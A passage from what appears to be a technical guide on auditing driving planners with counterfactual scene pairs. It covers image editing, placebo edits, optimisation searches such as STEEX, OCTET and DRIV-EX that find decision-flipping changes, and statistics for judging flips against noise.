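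Attention weights therefore can't replace the pairs for this planner. But "relevant" means only that PlanT reacted when an object was removed, and a large R for a car parked behind a barrier would suggest that PlanT relies on a spurious cue. Removing one object at a time also misses vehicles that block the road together, as in the left-turn case described earlier.

Most of the work in simulation is building the road and the traffic. After that, each new pair takes little more than another run of the model. The auditor has to compare the same frozen moment in both versions, because if the simulation runs on after a car has been deleted, the car behind it speeds up, and a few seconds later the scenes differ in several ways. A closed-loop test allows this on purpose, but its result can't be attributed to a single factor.

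The typical fault of simulated pairs is a lack of realism. Deleting entries from a list of objects doesn't test how a camera-based planner responds to lit tail lights. To test that, the simulator must draw the lamps, their glow on a wet road and the way a camera blurs them at night. A model trained on real footage may respond differently to the drawn version, so a failure on simulated pairs needs at least some confirmation on real images.

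### Editing a recorded image

Some editing tools use inpainting, which removes an object from a real frame and fills the gap with plausible background. Others follow a written instruction such as "turn the traffic light red", and still others search for the edit by optimisation. Panda and colleagues used inpainting to build their image set, Counter-nuScenes, because a blacked-out or blurred patch would itself make the frame unlike the images the model was trained on.

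Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, describe a pipeline that makes such edits automatically. It has five steps.

1. An object detector lists what is in the front-camera image and where.
2. A vision-language model receives the image and the list and proposes at most one edit that suits the scene. For example, it should propose adding a pedestrian only where there is a crossing.
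3. A program checks the proposal against a closed list, which covers the colour and presence of traffic lights, the presence of pedestrians, and the presence and position of stop signs. It skips the scene if the proposal is invalid.
4. An image editor carries out the written instruction.
5. The planner runs again on the edited image, with the car's past motion and the route instruction unchanged.

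The pipeline produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145, turned a red light green in 95 and added a stop sign in 46. The other 136 images fell into six smaller groups, including only 14 images with a pedestrian removed. The vision-language model had found nothing suitable to edit in most of the 385 scenes that the pipeline skipped.

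The researchers built the planner themselves, and it uses a single camera. It generates 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds and selects the one it scores best. In one illustrated scene, turning the green lights red changed the selected path from driving on to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path. These scenes show that the planner can respond to an edited signal, but not how often it does.

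Gagvani and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the planner's internal activity with a small number of active features at a time. They amplified each of the features that had responded most to an edit and measured whether the planner braked more. The direction of the effect matched the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The change in the planned path is much better evidence of what the planner responds to than these features are.

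A separate test ran each of 9,000 images with every combination of three route instructions and two histories of past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, compared with 26.1% for the route instruction and 24.0% for the past motion. Interactions involving the image added another 18.5%. So the planner uses its camera, but a visible edit may not change the plan because the other inputs outweigh it.

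A one-factor pair requires keeping those inputs fixed, but doing so can produce a scene in which no response would be adequate. Suppose the recorded car is travelling at 50 km/h and the editor places a stationary van eight metres ahead. No driver could stop in time, so a plan that hits the van proves very little about the model. The auditor should check the distance and speed before accepting such an edit.

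The paper shows three ways its own pipeline fails. In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted parked cars. In a second, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. In a third, it added a clearly visible stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter.

The first image should not be in an audit. The second could be, if the expected response is "no change". The third may be what the auditor is looking for, since a planner that barely reacts to a plain stop sign may be missing a legitimate cue. The researchers had good reason to concentrate on edits that strongly affected behaviour, because they were studying internal features. An auditor who did the same would discard pairs that expose failures, so the decision to keep or reject a pair has to come before anyone sees the planner's output.

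Recorded object positions can replace the detector and the vision-language model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, used them to find 400 daytime frames with a car ahead and 400 with an open road. They removed the car from the first group, added a pedestrian to the second, and made night-time and rainy versions, producing 400 pairs of each kind. They then measured how much each edit shifted a model's internal description of the scene. Object edits shifted their own 16-token description 1.41 times as much as weather and lighting edits did, compared with 0.19 to 0.43 times for three standard alternatives. This is promising, but the test does not measure a planner's decisions, which could stay the same even when the description changes.

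### How often the edits succeed

*TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial image editors on 30 removals and 30 insertions of road users, running each case twice. A removal succeeded if the road user was gone without a visible remnant or duplicate. An insertion succeeded if the new road user stood in the requested place and blended into the scene. The team separately scored whether the inserted road user's position, heading, size and contact with the road suited the lane.

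| Editor | Insertions completed (%) | Insertions that fitted the lane (%) | Removals completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 71.7 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 68.3 | 73.3 | 81.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 58.3 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Inserting a car was harder than removing one for every editor. Removal only requires filling in a patch of road, but an inserted car must be the right size for its distance, face the right way, touch the ground and be lit correctly. The editors differed more at night.

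For an audit of 200 pairs, the best editor's rates imply about 20 bad removals or 47 bad insertions. These estimates are rough because each rate comes from 60 outputs. The true success rate for removals with GPT Image 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The images also came from fixed roadside cameras at two sites, where distant road users are small. In footage from a car's own camera, the vehicle ahead is close, so a fault covers more pixels.

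Many planners need video, which is harder still. When Li and colleagues had video generators continue an edited frame for eight seconds, the best one met all their conditions in 55.0% of outputs. With a checked and corrected first frame, it met them in 66.7%. Failures included removed cars reappearing and traffic moving when it should have stayed still. Video editing is also slow compared with running a planner. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system that edits recorded driving scenes from written instructions, takes minutes per scene on one graphics processor.

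### A checklist for edited pairs

**Changes outside the edited area.** The auditor should subtract one image from the other and check for differences outside the intended edit. Li and colleagues used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, which is zero for identical images. The four editors averaged between 0.052 and 0.081 outside the edited area. Li and colleagues took this to mean that most failures were local, but the average can be low even if an editor deleted a parked car from one image. Pasting the original pixels back outside the edited area removes unintended changes there but can leave a seam.

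**Leftover shadows and reflections.** *BeyondMasks* (2026), a test of video object removal, found that tools often removed an object but left its shadow, its reflection or its effect on the lighting. This is a serious fault in a tail-light audit, because the model may be using the red glow on the road. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) excluded any pair in which red glare remained after the software had erased the vehicle. They also had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. For removing such traces, a tool that can edit beyond the object's outline scored 4.67, while the other two scored 3.44 and 3.21. The area marked for editing should therefore include the shadow and the glow from the start. Otherwise, the check for changes outside that area will reject the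 better edit.

**Agreement across cameras and earlier frames.** If a planner receives several camera views, a car removed from one view must be removed from every other view that shows it. It must also be removed from any earlier frames the planner receives, because real cars don't suddenly vanish between frames. Manalu and colleagues outlined the object in one frame, used software to track it through the rest of that camera's video, and corrected the outlines by hand. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object. For one model, 157 objects required 1,332 outlines, an average of more than eight each. Their rating questions covered realism, removal, leftover traces and preservation of the rest of the image, but not consistency between frames, so an auditor should add a question about flicker.

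**Human review.** Reviewers should first judge whether the edited image looks real on its own, then compare it with the original. Manalu and colleagues followed this order. Reviewers should not know which tool made the edit or what the planner decided. The auditor should also record which pairs were rejected and why. Edits probably fail more often at night, on wet roads and in crowded streets, so an audit that drops failed edits without reporting them will end up covering mostly clear days and empty roads.

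A placebo edit is similar in size and kind to the real edit but should not change the planner's behavior. It measures how much the planner reacts to the editing itself. The clearest designs come from outside driving. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) pairs each erased lesion with a control image in which the same tool fills a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) instead uses the same software on the same region as the real edit but preserves the cue. The two designs test different things, and a tail-light audit can use both.

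| Image | Tail lights | What the editor did |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lit | Nothing |
| Test edit | Dark | Repainted the lamps as unlit |
| Placebo in the same place | Lit | Repainted the lamps as lit |
| Placebo elsewhere | Lit | Repainted a patch of similar size on a nearby wall |
| Another real scene | Dark | Nothing |

If the planner changes its decision only for the test edit, the lights are the likely reason. If it also changes its decision for the placebo edit in the same place, it may be reacting to altered texture around the lamps. The last row, an unedited scene with dark lamps, follows the medical study, which included unedited images without lesions. These unedited cases catch a model that has learned to detect edits and bases its answer on whether it finds one.

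Placebo edits can still have a small effect on a model's output. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) found that placebo edits moved two vision-language models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Those models were answering questions about ordinary photographs, and the effect on a planner could be larger or smaller.

A placebo also can't reveal every bias of the editing tool. An inpainting model fills a gap with likely content, so it might replace a removed car with an empty lane in one street and a kerb in another. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) dealt with this by remaking all its edited images with a second tool of a different design, and its main finding held. An auditor who can't remake every pair can remake a random sample and the pairs on which the planner failed.

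## Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

An auditor can build pairs only for factors they think of, and few people would think to test whether a coloured reflection on a building makes a model drive on. To find other factors, the auditor can choose a scene and a decision the model did not make, then have an optimiser search for the smallest meaningful change to the scene that produces that decision. Whatever the optimiser changed is a candidate factor.

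Suppose the model from the opening example has stopped behind a stationary car with its tail lights on, and the auditor uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make the model drive on. If the optimiser returns the same street with the tail lights off, the search has exposed a fault, because a good driver would still stop. If it returns an empty lane, driving on is the correct decision.

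### The search objective

Call the original scene x, the model M and the target decision y. The optimiser looks for a new scene x′ that minimises

L_decision(M(x′), y) + λ · L_dist(x, x′).

The decision loss, L_decision, is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to y. It falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The distance, L_dist, grows as x′ moves away from the original, and the weight λ sets how much each unit of distance adds to the total loss. The table gives an invented example in which the target decision is "go".

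| Candidate scene | p | Decision loss | Distance | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Tail lights dark | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 5.11 |
| Car gone and street repainted | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 40.01 |

With λ = 0, the optimiser repaints the whole street, and the auditor can't tell which part of the change mattered. With λ = 0.3, it darkens the tail lights. With λ = 10, the penalty for any change outweighs the gain, so the optimiser returns the original scene and the search fails.

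If the optimiser may alter each pixel freely, the cheapest solution is usually an adversarial perturbation, which a person can't see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the two procedures are formally equivalent, and locate the difference in whether the change has a meaning. Search methods for images therefore add a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The optimiser adjusts z and leaves the pixels to the generator, so the objective becomes

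L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z_q, z),

where z_q is the code that reproduces the original scene. To know which way to adjust z, the optimiser calculates how the decision loss would respond to a small change in each number. This calculation, the gradient, runs backwards through both the model and the generator.

### Changing appearance with STEEX

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this objective to street scenes. One network labels every pixel of the photograph with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or traffic light. A second network summarises the appearance of each class in a separate code, and the generator produces an image from the label map and the codes. The label map stays fixed during the search, so the optimiser can turn a signal green or darken a lamp, but it can't move, add or remove a car.

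STEEX measures distance as the sum of the squared changes to the codes. When the researchers removed this distance term in tests on face portraits, a recognition network matched fewer of the edited portraits to the same person. The share fell from 97.6% to 65.2% for a smile classifier and from 96.0% to 37.0% for an age classifier.

The driving model under study classified single images as "move forward" or "stop or slow down". The researchers had trained it on BDD-OIA, about 20,000 street scenes labeled with the actions each situation allows. It had never controlled a car, so its faults illustrate what the method can find and don't describe any vehicle on sale.

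In one scene, the search changed the classifier's decision from "stop" to "move forward" by turning the traffic light green and switching off the brake lights of the car ahead. Either change alone might have been enough, so Jacob and colleagues repeated the search with only the traffic-light code free to change. The decision flipped again, although a stopped car was still blocking the way. This is a fault in the classifier, because a competent driver would have waited.

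The researchers also ran searches in which only the buildings could change. Green gleams on the façades produced "move forward" and red ones produced "stop". An auditor would probably not have listed this factor beforehand. Because the search was restricted to buildings, the result shows that façades can sway this classifier, but not how often they do so in ordinary footage.

There is some evidence that the search changes the features a model uses. Jacob and colleagues trained three age classifiers, one each on the top, middle and bottom of faces. The search changed hats and hair more for the top classifier than for the other two, noses, glasses and eyes more for the middle one, and necks more for the bottom one. An auditor could run the same kind of check on a driving model trained with a known fault.

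### Moving objects with OCTET

STEEX cannot detect that a model's decision depends on the distance to the next car, because it does not move objects when it edits a picture. It also uses a single code for all the cars in a scene, so their brake lights tend to change together. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions with a generator that builds each picture from 40 "blobs".

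A blob is an ellipse that stands for one element of the scene, such as a car. Five numbers, written φₖ for blob k, give its centre (two numbers), size, proportions and angle. A longer list, ψₖ, describes its style, including colour and lighting. A blob whose size is zero or less doesn't appear, so the optimiser can add a car by raising a blob's size above zero. The generator learned to divide scenes this way from BDD100k's street images, without object labels.

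The method has three steps.

1. An encoder network makes a first estimate of the blobs in the photograph.
2. An optimiser refines the estimate until the generated picture resembles the photograph and produces similar activity inside the driving model. If the reconstruction lost a distant red light, the model might already answer "go" before the search had begun.
3. A second optimisation adjusts the blobs to reach the target decision at the smallest distance. The driving model and the generator stay fixed throughout.

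The distance treats every object separately, and also separates an object's place from its look:

L_dist = Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ^q‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ^q‖₁).

The superscript q marks the original values, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, which favours changes to a few objects. Under a squared distance like the one in STEEX, changing ten numbers by 0.1 each gives a distance of 0.1, while changing one number by 1 gives a distance of 1, so spreading a change across the scene keeps the distance smaller. With absolute differences, both distances are 1, so the optimiser does better to concentrate the change on whichever number affects the decision most.

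Zemni and colleagues also studied classifiers trained on BDD-OIA, but with separate yes-or-no outputs for "forward", "stop", "left" and "right". Each output indicates whether the situation allows the action, so a model can output yes for both "forward" and "stop". This makes a flip to "stop" a weaker result than a planner braking, since the model may still allow "forward".

The distance to the car in front affected the "forward" and "stop" decisions when the optimiser could change both position and style, and the brake lights affected them when it could change only style. Both can be legitimate cues. For "left", the search added a continuous line to the road, which suggests the classifier had been relying on the line's absence.

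An auditor can also confine the search to chosen blobs. In one scene, the car in front appeared to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not output "stop". When the search could change only that car, it flipped the decision to "stop" by moving the car closer and making its brake lights more prominent. When the researchers instead let the search change only car blobs that were not visible in the scene, it flipped the decision by adding another vehicle with its brake lights on. They call this finding unexpected and suggest investigating the model further.

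That result could mean that the classifier reacts to brake lights wherever they appear, like the model that stops for a car parked one lane over. But the search added a vehicle and lit its brake lights in the same edit, and the vehicle alone may have been enough to flip the decision. Testing two more images, one with the added vehicle's brake lights off and one with them on, would distinguish between these explanations. The expected response would also depend on which lane the vehicle is in.

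These searches all targeted a yes-or-no answer, but many planners output a path. The objective still works if the auditor can express the target as a loss, such as the amount by which the planned speed exceeds 5 km/h. Zemni and colleagues did something similar with a network that marks the drivable part of the road. They altered its output by hand, for instance by removing a side lane, and searched for a scene that would produce the altered output. The resulting edits to lane markings and vehicles indicated that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

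### Searching written scenes with DRIV-EX

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) applies the search to planners that take text as input. Each planner receives a description of a motorway scene that gives the car's own speed, acceleration, type and size, and the type, speed and distance of nearby vehicles. It outputs a digit for "keep lane", "left lane change" or "right lane change", followed by the car's planned positions for the next four seconds. The team fine-tuned three language models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) for this task on highD, a collection of recorded motorway traffic.

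Text is harder to search than a latent code because there is no word halfway between "car" and "truck". But a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as an embedding, a list of numbers that an optimiser can adjust. DRIV-EX starts with the embeddings of the original description and repeats three operations.

1. It replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token, runs the planner on the resulting text and calculates the loss for the target digit.
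2. It uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the embeddings.
3. A second copy of the language model, fine-tuned to write scene descriptions, rewrites the scene. A bias pulls each token towards the adjusted embeddings and another pulls it towards the original text.

After 15 rounds, the program takes the rewritten scenes that flipped the digit and keeps the one most similar to the original. Forcing one digit usually redirects the whole plan. The planned path agreed with the digit in 100% of the rewritten scenes for Llama3, 91.8% for Mistral and 90.0% for Qwen2.5.

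The table gives results for scenes in which the planner had made a safe choice and the target was a dangerous lane change. A valid rewrite had to flip the digit, keep the description's format and stay close to the original on a standard measure of text similarity.

| Planner | Scenes | Digit flipped (%) | Flipped and valid (%) | Valid, and the plan led to a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 56.0 |
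| Mistral-7B | 49 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 58.9 | 34.4 | 22.2 |

PEZ, an older method with no rewriting step, flipped the digit in at least 96.7% of scenes for every planner. But only 45.3%, 42.9% and 23.3% of its scenes were valid, because many were garbled.

"Dangerous" here means only that the recorded path implied a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant, although drivers in real traffic speed up, slow down and make room. The researchers selected scenes that met this condition, and the target was the lane change the recorded driver had made. They also tuned the method on the same 75 scenes they used to score Llama3, so the method's success rate on new scenes may be lower.

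The best evidence for DRIV-EX comes from faults that Cardiel and colleagues planted deliberately. They trained one planner on data in which the vehicle was always a "truck" before a right lane change and a "car" before a left one. The planner's F1 score for choosing the manoeuvre (1 is perfect) was 0.95 on data with the same pattern, 0.59 on ordinary data and 0.26 on data with the pattern reversed. The DRIV-EX search changed the vehicle type in 17 of 19 cases (89%), and changed the other items it could edit 8.0% of the time.

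A second planner had learned to rely on the last digit of the other vehicles' speeds, a detail most people reading the descriptions would overlook. The search changed these digits in 52.9% of 135 cases, compared with 5.3% for other items. The new digit matched the planted pattern in 34.0% of cases, or nearly two-thirds of the changes, whereas random changes would have matched about a third of the time.

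The researchers then looked for faults they had not planted. In 33 scenes, the search changed Llama3's decision from "keep lane" to a right lane change that led to a collision. In more than half of these scenes, the search altered the car's sideways speed. The original speeds were between 0 and 0.43 km/h to the right, and the new ones were between 0.47 and 4.0 km/h. In a group of eight scenes, a forward speed above 97 km/h pushed Llama3 towards a left lane change. Cardiel and colleagues think Llama3 may have learned this from overtaking, in which faster cars move left.

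The paper describes the sideways speed as a shortcut that the planner puts ahead of safety. This shortcut is less clearly spurious than the planted faults, because a car already drifting right is often changing lanes. The planner's error is to continue the manoeuvre when another vehicle is in the way. The edited scene may also report a sideways drift that doesn't match the car's listed positions over the previous two seconds, since the paper doesn't list them as editable.

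Retraining gave little support to the shortcut explanation. When the researchers removed sideways speed and acceleration from the descriptions, collisions on the full validation set of 24,000 scenes fell only from 753 to 736, a difference that could easily come from chance. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in the planned forward position.

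A search for dangerous scenes can leave out the model's decision. *CounterScene* (2026) finds the road user whose behaviour is keeping a scene safe, such as a driver who yields, and removes that road user's safety margin. This produces hard test scenes, but it doesn't reveal which cues a planner relies on, because the search looks for a change that makes the scene dangerous rather than one that flips the planner's decision.

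### Why a flip is weak evidence

STEEX reached its target decision in more than 99.5% of cases for every classifier the researchers tried. OCTET's rate varied with λ and was close to 100% at best. Zemni and colleagues conclude that such methods can offer an explanation in almost any situation. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about the model's quality from the number of flips. Even a flawless driver would change from "go" to "stop" in nearly every scene if an optimiser could add a red light or put a car across the lane. To judge the model, an auditor has to look at what changed in the scene and whether a sound driver would have changed the decision too.

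The search also returns only the smallest change it finds that flips the decision. If moving a car counts as a smaller change than darkening its tail lights, the result will show a moved car, even when the model would have reacted just as wrongly to the lights. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model doesn't rely on tail lights just because a search left them unchanged. The size of a change has no natural unit either. Jacob and colleagues note that the codes for different classes can be on different scales, so a small number may mean a large visible change to a building and a slight one to a traffic light.

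When the result contains several changes, the auditor can try undoing them. Cardiel and colleagues added this step to DRIV-EX. They restored each group of altered words to its original value, alone and in combination with others, and kept the best version. The scenes found for Llama3 had 2.8 altered groups on average, so this took only about seven extra tests per scene. The share of valid flips rose from 61.3% to 65.3% for Llama3 and from 34.4% to 55.6% for Qwen2.5. The same approach would work for blobs, and it would be useful there because people can overlook visible evidence. In a user study of OCTET, some participants missed a planted fault even after seeing OCTET's edited images.

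The generator's traces remain in the picture even after changes are undone. Zemni and colleagues compared the edited scenes with the original photographs using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. Scores for both STEEX and OCTET were roughly between 0.4 and 0.5, so each edited scene differs from its photograph in much more than the chosen factor. A fairer pair is the edited picture and the generator's reconstruction of the original, since both have passed through the same network. The auditor should first check that the model makes the same decision for the reconstruction as for the photograph.

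The generator also limits which faults a search can find. OCTET's images are 512 by 256 pixels, so a distant signal may cover only a few pixels, and a generator trained on everyday streets is unlikely to produce a mattress lying in the road. DRIV-EX keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it cannot add a vehicle to the description or delete one.

### Searching without access to the model

STEEX, OCTET and DRIV-EX all need gradients, so the auditor must have the model's weights and be able to backpropagate through the model. A manufacturer has this access to its own planner, but an outside auditor may only be able to submit scenes and see the resulting decisions.

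*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes TIME, a search that needs only the model's decisions on a collection of images. It sorts the images by decision and teaches the image generator Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each group. To flip a "stop" decision, it regenerates the image using the word for "move forward" and checks whether the model's decision has changed.

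On a forward-or-stop classifier for BDD100k images, TIME flipped the decision in 81.8% of cases, compared with 99.9% for ACE, an earlier gradient-based method by the same researchers. The methods differed more in how closely the edited images matched the originals, with ACE scoring 0.997 and TIME 0.765 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that TIME alters most of the picture.

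In one example produced with TIME, the classifier's decision changed from "stop" to "move forward" after the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared. Blur is a plausible spurious cue because it shows that the car with the camera was already moving, and a classifier that relied on it would have a version of the inertia problem. But TIME can't establish that the classifier relied on blur, because the lights changed too. The word TIME learns for "move forward" also captures whatever the "move forward" images have in common, including features the classifier ignores.

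Gagvani and colleagues' pipeline also runs without gradients, and its edits are much easier to interpret than TIME's. However, it can only make edits from a fixed list, so it could never have produced a red gleam on a wall.

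## Measuring the change and separating it from noise

A planner rarely gives exactly the same output for two different images, even when the difference between them doesn't matter. An auditor therefore needs to measure how much the output changed and estimate how much it would have changed by chance.

### Decision flips and trajectory shifts

A decision flip is a change from one discrete decision to another between the two scenes in a pair, such as from go to stop. A trajectory shift is the distance between the paths planned for the two scenes. If the planner outputs only a path, the auditor has to set a rule before the test for turning that path into a decision. For example, "stop" could mean a planned speed below 5 km/h at the end of the path.

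Many planners draw several possible paths at random. Panda and colleagues average these before comparing the scenes. If the planner draws K paths and pₖ,ₜ is the position on path k at time step t, the mean path is

p̄ₜ = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ,ₜ.

The average deviation (AD) and final deviation (FD) between the mean paths for the original and edited scenes are

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ^edit − p̄ₜ^orig‖ and FD = ‖p̄_T^edit − p̄_T^orig‖,

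where T is the number of time steps and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. Suppose the original mean path is 5, 10 and 15 metres ahead at three time steps, and the edited one is 5, 8 and 9 metres ahead. The gaps are 0, 2 and 6 metres, so AD is 2.7 metres and FD is 6 metres.

Both measures compare two paths from the same planner, so they need no recording of a human driver. But they don't show the direction of the change. FD would also be 6 metres if the edited path had ended 6 metres further on. Manalu and colleagues, who use the same two distances, point out that a larger value doesn't mean a worse or less safe path. The auditor should therefore also record a signed quantity, such as the change in planned speed.

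Averaging the sampled paths can be misleading. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path runs straight through it. For a go-or-stop decision, the share of sampled paths that stop is more informative than the mean path.

Counting flips and measuring shifts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur of a pale dog in small steps and measured the average change per step in the output of three cat-or-dog classifiers. One classifier had been trained on ordinary photographs and two on photographs in which fur colour correlated with species. The average changes were nearly equal, at 0.0099 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones, and all three were statistically significant. Only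 the biased classifiers flipped their answer, so an auditor who counted only flips would have missed the ordinary classifier's sensitivity to fur colour. Measuring only shifts would have shown little difference between the three.

A flip also depends on how close the model already was to a different decision. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built, when the two best candidate paths have nearly equal scores, a trivial disturbance can change the selection and move the path by metres. The researchers record the gap between the two scores, which an auditor could use to flag such cases.

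When the factor can vary by degrees, the auditor can look for the point where the decision flips. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) narrowed the gap between two parked cars in CARLA in twelve steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The planner TFv6 attempted the gap half the time at a width of about 2.82 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06. Another planner, BridgeDrive, drove on at every width, even when the parked cars blocked the lane completely. A single pair with gaps of 3.6 and 3.2 metres would probably have shown no flip for either planner.

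### Removing 3,062 objects from street scenes

Counter-nuScenes, the image set that Panda and colleagues built by inpainting, is a useful test of these measures because the researchers repeated every run. They took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and removed the objects one at a time, which gave 3,062 edited images. They then ran Alpamayo 1, an earlier relative of Alpamayo-1.5, three times on all the original and edited images. Each run used a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws.

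| Object removed | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Middle half of ADs (m) | Largest AD (m) | Number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.663 | 1.889 | 0.085–0.763 | 3.931 | 47 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.540 | 1.454 | 0.117–1.003 | 2.037 | 17 |
| Truck | 0.505 | 1.419 | 0.089–0.703 | 3.548 | 183 |
| Traffic light | 0.482 | 1.399 | 0.071–0.624 | 4.534 | 531 |
| Person | 0.458 | 1.318 | 0.059–0.643 | 5.276 | 604 |
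| Bicycle | 0.399 | 1.022 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.888 | 28 |
| Car | 0.348 | 0.984 | 0.054–0.393 | 7.782 | 1,566 |
| Umbrella | 0.284 | 0.759 | 0.029–0.316 | 1.896 | 20 |
| Other | 0.403 | 1.154 | 0.130–0.580 | 1.588 | 66 |

Most removals had little effect, and a few large shifts raised the averages. Three quarters of the car removals moved the path by less than 0.4 metres on average, but one moved it by nearly 8 metres.

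Removing red lights moved the path about 3.3 times as far as removing green ones (0.758 against 0.229 metres), and the ratio was about the same at the end of the path (2.241 against 0.672 metres). The researchers suggest that removing a red light changes more because a car waiting at one has a more constrained path. AD has no direction, however, so the figures alone don't show that the model drove on once the red light had gone. The researchers could also identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, because the others were too dark, overexposed or dominated by their grey housing.

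Fire hydrants came second in the table, ahead of trucks, traffic lights and people, but there were only 17 of them. Leaving out the hydrant with the largest shift lowers their average from 0.540 to about 0.446 metres, below the average for people. Buses stay in first place when the bus with the largest shift is left out.

In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest AD. It was the only tennis racket in the data, so tennis rackets ranked first in 100% of their appearances. But every scene has a top-ranked object, even if the planner ignores all the objects and their order is random.

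The order of the objects changed considerably across the three seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank by AD, and 34.1% stayed within two places. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. The results for FD were almost the same. On average, an object's highest and lowest ranks were 4.7 places apart. The average scene had about 15 objects, and three random orderings of 15 objects would put those ranks about 7.5 places apart. So the rankings contain some information, but chance strongly affects them.

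Chance also inflates AD, because a distance can't be negative. Suppose the sampled positions at each time step scatter around their average with a standard deviation of σ metres in each direction, and the planner draws K paths independently for each image. Even if the edit has no effect, the expected distance between the two mean paths is σ√(π/K). With invented values of σ = 0.5 and K = 6, that is 0.36 metres, about the average AD for removing a car. The paper doesn't give K, and it doesn't report placebo edits or compare unedited images with themselves. The researchers could use their existing runs to compute the AD between paths planned for the same unedited image under two seeds.

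Some conclusions about whole classes of objects are more reliable. Seed noise largely averages out over 183 trucks and 1,566 cars, so removing a truck probably moves the path more, on average, than removing a car. By chance, an object would rank first about 6.9% of the time (210 scenes divided by 3,062 objects). Buses ranked first in 19.1% of their appearances and trucks in 16.4%. People (7.9%) and traffic lights (7.7%) were barely above chance.

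Removing a bus also requires repainting more of the image, so this result doesn't show that the planner pays particular attention to buses. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those in second place. Separating the two explanations would require a placebo edit of the same size. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar comparison in 15,364 scenes by masking either the road users or a random area of equal size.

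The red-green difference is also large enough to follow up, although that requires scenes with matched speeds. Claims about which single object mattered most in a particular scene do not hold up when the seed changes. Neither does the finding that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws on the scene as a whole, but random disturbances would also bring the path closer about half the time.

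All these results come from a model given less than its usual input. The researchers blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, whereas the Alpamayo models that Manalu and colleagues tested receive four camera views and several earlier frames. A still image can't show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing, so the same removals could have different effects when the model has its full input.

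### A worked example with 200 pairs

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor collects 200 independent street scenes in which a car is parked beside the lane with its lights off, then edits each image to switch on the car's tail lights. The expected response is "no change".

| Decision in the original | Go after the edit | Stop after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 150 | 26 |
| Stop | 6 | 18 |

The decision flips from go to stop in 26 pairs and from stop to go in 6. The model stopped in 24 of the original scenes and stops in 44 of the edited ones, so the net effect is (26 − 6)/200, or 10 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is

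0.10 ± 1.96 × √(32 − 20²/200)/200,

which runs from 4.6 to 15.4 points.

McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could easily arise by chance. If the lights had no systematic effect, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The 168 pairs without a flip say nothing about direction and drop out, as the derivation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also shows. The chance of getting six or fewer of one kind in 32 tosses is

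Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(32, k)/2³² = 1,149,017/4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00027,

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 32. Doubling this to allow for an imbalance in either direction gives p ≈ 0.0005.

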